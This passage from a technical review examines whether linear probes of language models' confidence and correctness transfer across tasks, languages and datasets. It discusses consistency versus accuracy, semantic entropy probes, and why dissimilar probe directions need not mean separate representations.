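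The choice of layer also affected the results. The team used TriviaQA to pick each model's layer, which was layer 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Switching to layer 32 raised the trivia direction's AUROC from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K and from 0.835 to 0.979 on simple sums. Choosing the layer from test results inflates these scores, but they still fit Poulis and colleagues' argument for probing many layers.

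Directions from the narrower datasets transferred less reliably than the one from TriviaQA. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA's wide range of subjects leaves fewer accidental patterns for a probe to learn. Proponents of the shared-signal view usually explain failed transfer this way. If they are right, many of the failures in other studies come from narrow training data.

A cut-off chosen on trivia often failed to transfer, even where the ranking transferred well. For Ministral 8B, the AUROC on cities was 0.840, but the trivia cut-off gave an accuracy of 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a direction and cut-off from the cities dataset.

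### Stated confidence and delegation

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. If a shared confidence signal guides behaviour, changing it should change what the model does. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) tests this in instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

The study first found directions that track uncertainty in the model's answer logits while it answers factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions transferred to other datasets and to two other kinds of behaviour: stating confidence, and deciding whether to answer a question or delegate it.

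This target is closer to output consistency than to correctness, so the shared part may be consistency, which the next section takes up.

To see whether the directions have any effect on the model, the study steers along them. In the usual form of steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the steering. Steering changed how the model delegated, so moving the hidden state along these directions is enough to influence the decision.

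Ablation is the opposite test. It removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction. For a v of length 1, the usual formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

If delegation depended entirely on v, ablating v should stop delegation from tracking uncertainty. But ablation had weaker and more selective effects than steering. This may be because the model stores its uncertainty redundantly, for example along both v and a second direction, u. If later layers use both, adding to v changes the decision, but removing v leaves the information in u. The study concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but "not uniquely necessary".

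Steering alone can mislead, because a large enough push may move the hidden state to values it never takes in ordinary use. Ablation is a better test of what the model normally relies on, and its result was weak. The experiments support the claim that the signal can drive delegation, but they leave open how much it usually does.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) links a model's internal confidence to the confidence it reports. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B on a game in which it must answer or defer, and this training also improved the confidence the model stated in a separate task. The directions for reported confidence aligned with those for certainty about the answer. Intervening on them changed the reports but left accuracy mostly intact, which suggests that the intervention did not simply damage the model.

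*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that moving a hidden state from a high-confidence question into a low-confidence one had a stronger effect than the reverse.

These three experiments show that the same internal information can affect several behaviours. This is different from transfer between tasks, and none of the experiments shows that one confidence signal serves both factual recall and multi-step maths.

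### The same questions in other languages

Moving a probe from trivia to maths changes the knowledge a question requires, its wording and the steps needed to answer it all at once, so any of these could explain a failure. Translating a question changes the wording but not the fact required, so it tests whether a probe depends on the vocabulary and grammar of its training data.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They used two sets of questions that exist in all six languages. MKQA contains everyday factual questions, originally in English. Global-MMLU is a translated version of the MMLU exam questions, and the team kept only the questions that make sense without answer options.

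Their probe reads all the layers together. It computes a weighted average of the hidden states h₁ to h_L at one token,

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L,

where the weights α are positive and add up to 1, and then applies logistic regression to h̄. Training sets the layer weights as well as the direction.

The main experiments train the probe on French, so that Spanish can serve as a close relative and Japanese as a distant language. The team also trained probes on English. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MKQA, with the probe at the last token of the answer:

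| Tested in | Share of answers the model got right | AUROC, English-trained probe | AUROC, probe trained in the test language | ECE, English-trained probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Polish | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Russian | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Japanese | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

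The English-trained probe ranked answers much better than chance in every language. Its AUROC was within 0.09 of that of a probe trained in the test language, except in Japanese. On Global-MMLU, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.74 in the five other languages, at most 0.06 below that of the probe trained in the test language.

Transfer to Japanese sometimes worked, as when the French-trained probe for Llama reached 0.77 on Japanese MKQA. For Qwen3 8B, the French-trained probe scored only 0.64 on the same dataset, but a simple mean-difference direction scored 0.83. French and Japanese therefore shared usable information that the fitted probe missed. The mean-difference direction was inconsistent, though, and scored only 0.52 on the Japanese version of Global-MMLU.

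Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse as languages become less alike, while calibration depends more on whether the model is about equally accurate in both languages. A probe trained on a language where 38% of answers are right will tend to give scores that are too high in one where only 14% are. Their results for Llama do not fit this explanation neatly. The French-trained probe had an ECE of 0.54 on Spanish MKQA, although the model's accuracy in the two languages was nearly the same (0.27 and 0.24). In Russian, where accuracy was lower at 0.17, the ECE was only 0.11.

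The useful information was mostly in the middle layers, where earlier research had found that models represent different languages in similar ways. Disrupting those layers made the probes worse. Removing some later layers improved transfer, probably because the probes had learned features there that were specific to the training language.

These results make it unlikely that the probes depend mainly on particular words. The probes could still rely on other accidental cues, because a translated question keeps its subject. If a model is bad at questions about obscure rivers, a probe can learn to give such questions low scores, and it will do so in Japanese as well. Translation also doesn't change the skill a question requires, so these results give little evidence about whether trivia and algebra share a signal. The tests also cover two fairly small models and mostly European languages.

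### From statements to answers

Another way to look for a shared signal is to change where the answer comes from. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on short statements supplied to the model about six subjects, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They then tested whether the probes could judge answers to questions.

The tests on Llama-3.1-8B used 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, pairing each question with its correct answer and one wrong answer. They also used 20 answers that the model generated for each of a set of TriviaQA questions. Probes trained only on statements worked on both datasets. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself, which would be surprising if every dataset had its own direction. Short statements with clear labels may give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction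 than exam questions do.

Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the generated trivia answers. Before filtering, 55.29% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were right. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones, so the signal was useful but missed most of the wrong answers.

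The team also checked whether the pattern came from the probes themselves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same four types of probe on its hidden states for statements about animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so what the probes detect comes from the model's training.

More capable models seemed to represent truth more consistently. Probes trained on ordinary statements and tested on negated ones failed on all six subjects for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The bar was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success.

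Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(IK) generally transferred better in larger models. The linear probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues show a weaker trend. Averaged over cities, birth years and medals, their direction scored 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.78 for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.76 for Mistral 7B.

### Transfer beyond factual questions

Nearly all of the successful transfers above are from factual questions or statements to other factual questions. The subject, language or source may change, but the basic problem is still whether the model has learned some fact. Cohen et al. and Azizian et al. also found that probes transfer among general-knowledge datasets, so both sides can accept most of this evidence. The two sides disagree about transfer beyond factual recall.

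Confidence signals have transferred to a few tasks beyond factual recall. Simple arithmetic is one, though a model may answer "What is 5 plus 2?" from memory, much as it recalls a capital city. Bao and colleagues found that their probes, trained on statements, could also judge answers based on a supplied passage, and that most types of probe could judge summaries of news articles. These tasks are further from recall because the model has to compare a claim with the supplied text. GSM8K remains difficult, both for P(IK) trained on trivia and for the trivia directions of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

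*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports probes that transfer much better from MNLI to TriviaQA than from TriviaQA to MNLI. The probes predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. A probe trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, reached an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.986 for a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. The TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the MNLI probe.

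The paper suggests that the MNLI probe found a general error-detection feature, while the TriviaQA probe relied on features specific to trivia. If so, trivia questions may be poorly suited to finding a general direction, though most of the studies that support one start with trivia.

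## The view that consistency transfers and accuracy tracking does not

If an MNLI probe can detect something general while a TriviaQA probe detects something specific to trivia, a single probe might detect some of each. On this third view, part of a trained confidence score reflects how strongly the model favours one answer over the others, and that part carries over to new tasks. Another part reflects how often the model was right on questions like those in the training data, and it stops working when the questions change.

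### Two quantities that usually agree

Yax and colleagues separate the two parts with multiple-choice questions, because a model gives each option an exact probability. As before, accuracy is the probability of the correct option, and output consistency is C = 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy over the M options.

Suppose a model puts 0.94 on one of four options and 0.02 on each of the others. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.293 and log 4 is about 1.386, so C is about 0.79. The first and last rows of the table show this case with the favoured option right and then wrong:

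| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

A capable model is usually right when it strongly favours an option, so consistency and accuracy tend to rise together. But when a model is confidently wrong, consistency is high even though accuracy is low. As accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.02 in the table, consistency drops to zero and then climbs back to 0.79. A confidence score that follows consistency should therefore form a U when plotted against accuracy.

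### Training ten models to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues took ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and trained each one to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. They added a linear probe after the last layer and modified the model with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that take little compute to train. Training minimised the squared difference between the prediction and the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The adapted models could no longer answer questions, so all the answer probabilities come from the original models.

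The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the medical collection MedMCQA, and a generator of arithmetic problems such as "What is 48213 * 87?" MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, so with MedMCQA there were five datasets.

The team set aside about a tenth of each dataset for testing, keeping each topic entirely in either the training or the test set. The medical models trained on surgery, pharmacology and other fields, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit. The team chose the topics so that models were about equally accurate on the training and test questions, because harder test questions alone could have made a confidence score look worse.

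Before training, the models' stated percentage confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation between the probe's prediction and accuracy was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. Some of that gain may come from switching from a number the model writes to one that a probe computes, rather than from what the models learned. A probe fitted to the unmodified model would have been a closer baseline.

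### The U-shape on medical questions

For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test, the trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It formed the expected U when plotted against accuracy. The model predicted its accuracy well when it gave the correct option a high probability, but it was far too confident on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its real accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

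We should expect this floor from a predictor that can't detect confident mistakes. Suppose that on each question in a group, a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, and its preferred option is right 70% of the time. A predictor that can detect the strong preference, but not whether it is correct, minimises its squared error by predicting the group's average accuracy for every question. That average is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.66. The prediction would fall below 0.25 only if the model did worse than random guessing on the group as a whole.

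The pattern reversed on four-option arithmetic. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so even wrong answers that the model strongly favoured received low scores. Most of the other models behaved similarly. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the science and medical datasets, and 0.27 higher on the arithmetic ones.

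Yax and colleagues suspected that the similarity between training and test questions explained the difference. Ophthalmology is a new subject for a model trained on surgery, but multiplication by a single digit is close to the simple addition and harder multiplication that were in the training set.

### Testing each model on every dataset

To check this, the team tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table gives the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, so a negative number means that confidence followed consistency more closely:

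| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency everywhere else. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency even on arithmetic, so the earlier reversal can't be due to the arithmetic questions alone and depends on having trained on similar questions.

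These differences are evidence about which quantity confidence follows more closely after a change of dataset, but they don't show how useful the score is on the new dataset. Correlations of 0.80 and 0.94 differ by 0.14, but so do correlations of 0.10 and 0.24, and a score with the second pair would be nearly useless. The evidence also doesn't establish that consistency transfers without loss, or that the score contains no information about accuracy.

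The team also used an embedding model to turn each question into a vector, and measured each test question's average distance from the 100 most similar training questions. The further away a test question was, the more closely the trained confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

Much of this correlation may come from the arithmetic questions, which make up 62% of the test questions and are close to one another but far from everything else. When the team retrained the models with the probe at a middle layer, the predictions on arithmetic no longer tracked accuracy much better than consistency, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Distance may therefore matter less in general than the correlation of 0.49 suggests.

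The middle probe also followed consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test, its correlation was 0.88 with consistency and 0.76 with accuracy. This addresses the concern that a probe at the end of the stack might pick up consistency only because it is about to appear in the output, since the model computes its output probabilities from the hidden state there. The middle probe predicted accuracy less well overall, with an average correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.73 for the probe at the end.

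On the science and medical datasets, confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With more training, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test questions it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions, which did not help with new topics.

### First-person and third-person knowledge

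Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge. Someone who watched a model answer thousands of questions could learn that it is good at short sums and bad at pharmacology, without access to its hidden states. They compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge because it relies on a property of the model's own state that exists for any question.

Some of the earlier evidence fits this account well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a text classifier that used only the wording of questions, which makes it an outside observer of this kind. It did well on TriviaQA but transferred poorly. The directions found in Llama 3.3 70B also fit, since they tracked uncertainty in the answer logits and worked on other datasets.

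The GSM8K result is harder to explain. If models had a consistency signal for every question, a trivia probe that found it should have worked on maths problems too, but the trivia direction was close to chance on GSM8K for some models. This may be because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem has no settled distribution over answers at the end of the prompt, so a probe would have little consistency to detect. Yax and colleagues can't test this because their models answered without any written reasoning.

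Their experiment has other limits. All five datasets use the same layout of lettered options, so the results don't show whether consistency transfers when the format changes. The models were fairly small, and the team compressed their weights to 4 bits each to fit them on a single graphics processor. Training also altered the models, so the results describe what models learn when trained to predict accuracy. A linear probe on an unaltered model might find a different mixture.

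The paper also makes the stronger claim that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside". Training text contains falsehoods, and if a model learns a falsehood as firmly as a fact, both could produce the same internal signal. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it directly, since a general error detector could exist even if one wasn't learned from these datasets.

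Yax and colleagues also argue informally from capacity. If a system has n bits and uses m of them for knowledge, only n − m bits remain to describe the limits of all n. That may leave too little room for a complete description, but a rough one that identifies many confident mistakes could still fit.

### Probes trained on the spread of answers

If consistency is what transfers, a probe trained to predict it should do better on new tasks than one trained to predict correctness. Kossen and colleagues had already made this comparison in 2024 using semantic entropy, which measures the spread of a model's answers. This measure extends consistency to questions without fixed options. A second language model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other as answers to the same question, so they go in one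 group.

Semantic entropy requires several answers to every question, which takes five to ten times as much computation as answering once. Kossen and colleagues reduced this with semantic entropy probes. They computed the entropy for a set of training questions, divided the questions into high and low groups, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the group from one hidden state. They chose the cut-off that kept entropies as close as possible to their own group's average. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model.

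To check what the probe detects, the team gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions along with passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had not been trained on questions with passages, but its predicted probability of high entropy also fell, from a typical value of around 0.9.

They then used both kinds of probe to predict wrong answers. On questions from the training datasets, the two did about equally well, with average differences ranging from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 in favour of the entropy probes. On new datasets, the entropy probes did better in all six combinations of model and answer length, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

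This supports the third view. Kossen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that a correctness probe may learn which subjects in the training data the model is good at. Their other explanation is that correctness labels are noisy and come from outside the model, while entropy is a property of the model itself and so is easier to read from a hidden state.

The advantage was especially large on BioASQ, the only one of the four datasets with many yes/no questions. Such questions tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, and the team warns that a probe can predict entropy on BioASQ partly by detecting the question type. All four datasets are mainly factual, so the comparison doesn't test transfer from recall to multi-step reasoning, where results have been worst.

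Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tested a related method on two datasets that differ more. For each training question, they sampled 32 answers and used an embedding model to turn each into a vector that represents its meaning. They then trained a small neural network to predict the distribution q of these vectors from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The uncertainty score is

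H₂ = −log ∫ q(z)² dz,

where z is a point in the space of answer meanings. If the network expects all the answers to mean nearly the same thing, q is concentrated in a small region, the integral is large and the score is low.

The team trained these networks on TriviaQA or on MMLU questions rewritten without options, and tested each on both. These are the AUROCs for predicting wrong answers:

| Model | TriviaQA, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA, trained on MMLU | MMLU, trained on MMLU | MMLU, trained on TriviaQA |
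| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.595 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.574 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.748 | 0.717 | 0.635 | 0.595 |

Changing the training dataset lowered scores by an average of 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU. Phillips and colleagues describe this drop as limited, but MMLU scores were already low, and the fall from 0.64 to 0.59 removed more than a third of their average margin over chance. The transfer test also leaves out correctness probes, so it can't show whether answer spread transfers better than correctness.

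In tests within each dataset, correctness probes averaged 0.771 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on MMLU across seven models, against 0.759 and 0.628 for semantic entropy probes. On MMLU they also did slightly better than semantic entropy computed from the full set of sampled answers, which averaged 0.663. If correctness probes learn which subjects a model is good at, they should do well when the training and test questions come from the same dataset.

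### Stated confidence and output probabilities

Output consistency and semantic entropy both describe the distribution of a model's answers. The confidence a model states in words or numbers contains information beyond that distribution. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tried to explain the confidence that Gemma 3 27B stated about its trivia answers. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation, while the hidden state at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. Steering at that line break changed the stated confidence, but steering at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first word, had no effect.

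The additional information need not be about correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later decided whether to show their answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The main tests used two multiple-choice datasets and four models that did not write out their reasoning, including GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B.

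Kumaran then removed from the stated confidence everything that a linear fit could predict from the output probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the output probabilities everything that stated confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

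Hidden states showed a similar gap. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but its AUROC for predicting correctness was about 0.66. The two kinds of information lay in nearly perpendicular directions.

Yax and colleagues cite this work in support of their view and suggest that a model's commitment to an answer may be comparable to self-consistency in people. But the part of stated confidence that tracked commitment was the part left after removing the output probabilities, from which output consistency is computed. Commitment therefore seems to be at least partly separate from consistency, and a division into consistency and accuracy is too simple. This also means that a direction which changes whether a model delegates a question may reflect the model's readiness to commit and carry little information about whether the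 answer is right.

In models that reason before answering, stated confidence predicted correctness better than output probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. This may be because uncertainty in these models is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so the probabilities at the final answer capture only a little of it.

### Errors the model makes consistently

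If the part of a confidence score that transfers is mostly consistency, the score will be too high whenever a model strongly prefers a wrong answer. This can happen often on difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares a model's self-consistency, or how often it repeats its answer, with whether its most frequent answer is correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve tests but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than the other models but had the lowest correlation, 0.20. When its self-consistency was at least 0.8, its most frequent answer was wrong 48% of the time.

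A learned predictor of answer spread may catch some errors that the measured spread misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the measured spread is zero. The network that Phillips and colleagues trained can still give that question a higher uncertainty score if the model's hidden state resembles those for questions on which its answers varied. They think this partly explains why their network beat the measured spread on TriviaQA for four of seven models, even though it made its predictions before it had access to any answers.

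Probes may also detect more after the model has answered. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports that the hidden state just after an answer predicted which errors a model could correct, while its stated confidence and output probabilities did not. This is compatible with the results of Yax and colleagues, who measured confidence before the answer. Correctable errors are also a more favourable case for detection, because the model has the right answer available somewhere. Common misconceptions are a harder test of whether probes can beat measures based on the output.

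## Do dissimilar probe directions show separate representations?

Probes trained on different tasks usually have very different weights, and proponents of all three views have to explain why. When the weights are nearly perpendicular, supporters of task-specific signals infer that the model represents uncertainty separately for each task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* calls this inference "flawed".

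Perpendicular probe directions can carry the same information. Suppose two entries of the hidden state both rise when the model is confident. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, but both measure confidence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found an example in Llama 3.3 70B. The study trained a probe on true and false statements from several domains at once, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular by construction, but each one separated true from false statements well in every domain. These probes targeted truth rather than confidence, but the same geometry applies to any probe.

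### What counts as nearly perpendicular

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states with 4,096 entries, so the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is small, but it is about six times the typical size for random directions.

This baseline assumes that the directions are spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, which may be wrong. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the hidden states had 8,192 entries but fewer than 100 effective dimensions, because most of the variation lay along a few directions. Random directions confined to 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1. A cosine of 0.1 between two probes could therefore be well above chance or at chance, depending on how many dimensions the probes use.

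Papers also use the term "near-orthogonal" loosely. Azizian and colleagues set the limit at a cosine of 0.5, while Armstrong and colleagues set it at about 0.16, an angle of 81 degrees, in the original version of their paper.

### Weights that cancel noise

A probe's weights are usually not the direction in which right and wrong answers differ. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard way to fit a linear probe, sets the weights to

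w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies among answers with the same label and how the entries vary together. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that logistic regression gave nearly the same results as this formula on their data.

Suppose there are two datasets, A and B, and hidden states with only two features. In both datasets, right answers average 1 higher than wrong answers on the first feature and the same on the second, so δ = (1, 0). Both features have a variance of 1. The only difference is that the features have a correlation of +0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. Up to a constant, the optimal weights are

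Σ_A⁻¹δ ∝ (1, −0.8) and Σ_B⁻¹δ ∝ (1, 0.8).

The second feature gets a large weight although its average is the same for right and wrong answers. In A, when the first feature is high by chance, the second tends to be high too, so subtracting some of the second cancels part of the noise in the first. In B, the probe has to add some of the second feature instead. The cosine between the two probes is (1 − 0.64) / (1 + 0.64), or about 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees.

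For normally distributed scores, Ying and colleagues give the AUROC as

AUROC = Φ(s / √2), where s = w · δ / √(wᵀΣw)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity s is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, divided by the spread of scores within each group. For A's probe the gap is 1 on both datasets, but the spread is 0.6 on A and 1.71 on B.

| Direction | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
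| --- | --- | --- |
| A's optimal probe, (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| B's optimal probe, (1, 0.8) | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Shared mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Right and wrong answers differ in exactly the same way in both datasets, yet the two probes have a low cosine similarity and transfer poorly. A researcher who saw only the probes might wrongly conclude that the datasets have separate signals.

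Azizian and colleagues took two further tests as support for separate directions, and both would give the same result in this example. In one, they built a probe for each task from a weighted combination of the other six tasks' probes, and it did worse than the task's own probe. Here, a probe for B built from A's probe would score 0.66, compared with 0.88 for B's own probe.

In the other test, a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as the sum of the separate probes. Azizian and colleagues argue that if the probes had overlapped, adding them would have caused interference. But adding two identical probes gives the same direction, so overlap alone doesn't cause interference. The two probes in the example sum to (2, 0), which points along the shared mean difference. Training on equal amounts of A and B also gives that direction, because the correlations of +0.8 and −0.8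 cancel.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a decoder can give weight to sources with no relevant signal "simply to cancel out correlated noise". Its correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix. In the example, this turns both (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8) into (0.36, 0), so their cosine similarity rises from 0.22 to 1.

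Ying and colleagues use the covariance in a different way. They compare probes u and v with

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is now the covariance of the whole target dataset, with right and wrong answers together. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset. They used it to compare each transferred probe with one trained on the target dataset, across three models and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general text classification. In every condition it accounted for at least 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred. The ordinary cosine accounted for between 6% and 72%.

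The weighted cosine therefore predicts transfer much better, but partly because it nearly measures transfer itself. A probe whose scores agree with a good probe's will usually be good too. The weighted cosine doesn't show whether two tasks share a mean difference. In the example it is only 0.44 on B, although the mean difference is identical.

### Noise cancelling in real models

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much real probes gain by using more than the mean difference. They ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prewritten answers from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The mean-difference direction separated factual answers from false ones with an average AUROC of 0.834. A version of LDA with a stabilised covariance estimate reached 0.920, and logistic regression reached 0.952. Most of the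 gain over the mean difference therefore came from accounting for correlated noise, as in the example.

Lee and colleagues also removed the mean difference from the hidden states, and AUROC fell to 0.499. They conclude that a single direction dominates the signal, but the fall was almost guaranteed. Removing the mean difference gives right and wrong answers the same average in every direction, which leaves a linear probe no difference in averages to use. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The Confidence Manifold*, where they say their own removal experiments can't distinguish a one-dimensional signal from an eight-dimensional one.

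If changes in noise were the main reason for failed transfer, the mean difference should transfer better than a fitted probe. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, provide a test. They added "True" or "False" after a model's answer and trained probes on TriviaQA to predict whether the added word was accurate. They then used the probes on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. For Qwen-2.5-3b, all three linear probes used layer 11:

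| Probe | TriviaQA (validation) | HaluEval | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LDA | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Mean difference | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The mean difference was the worst of the three on TriviaQA and the best on both new datasets, as we would expect from the example. (The PopQA scores are less reliable, because the model often asked for clarification and the grader counted this as a wrong answer.) But for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3b, LDA transferred better than the mean difference on both datasets. Noise that changes between datasets may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain all of them.

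### Mean differences that disagree

The worked example assumes that the two datasets have the same mean difference. Lee and colleagues found that their three datasets did not. The absolute cosines between the mean differences ranged from 0.075 to 0.154, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. Noise cancelling can't explain these low cosines, because calculating a mean difference doesn't involve the covariance. The paper doesn't report the cosines' signs, so some pairs could be weakly opposed.

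Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of false answer. They split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, compared the mean differences from each half, and found cosines between 0.84 and 0.86. From this they argue that accidental features of the datasets are not the main cause of the low cosines between datasets. But I would expect such features to produce high cosines between the halves too, because both halves share TruthfulQA's format and writing style. The result is better evidence against sampling error, at least for TruthfulQA.

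A small pilot in the same paper kept the dataset, TruthfulQA, but changed who wrote the answers. The mean difference from the supplied answers scored 0.477 on answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B, and its cosine with the mean difference from the generated answers was −0.095. A separate direction for each subject or skill would not explain this. But the pilot had only 817 generated answers, and the paper doesn't report whether the direction computed from them predicts anything, so that direction may be mostly noise. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes trained on supplied statements worked on generated trivia answers.

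Transfer below chance is stronger evidence that mean differences disagree. When an LDA probe from dataset A scores dataset B, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers is

δ_Aᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ δ_B.

If the two mean differences are the same, this gap is positive regardless of the covariances. With roughly normal scores, a change in noise can then push AUROC down towards 0.5 but not below it. Random errors in the weights also pull AUROC towards 0.5 on average. Results consistently below chance, like those Cho and colleagues report for a TruthfulQA probe on HaluEval, require a mean difference that points partly the other way.

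Two probes can point in opposite directions and still rely on the same representation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained one probe on statements that followed an instruction to play a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. On ordinary true and false statements, this probe had an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing its scores would give about 0.72, so the probe had probably learned to track whether statements were true, but with the labels reversed.

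### Two probes from the same dataset

Two probes for the same signal will differ if there isn't enough training data. To find out how much, researchers can split a dataset in half, train a probe on each half and compute the cosine between the two probes. If that cosine is 0.3, a cosine of 0.25 between probes from different datasets is hardly evidence that the datasets have different directions. Azizian and colleagues average their cosines over five runs but don't report the cosine between probes trained on halves of the same dataset.

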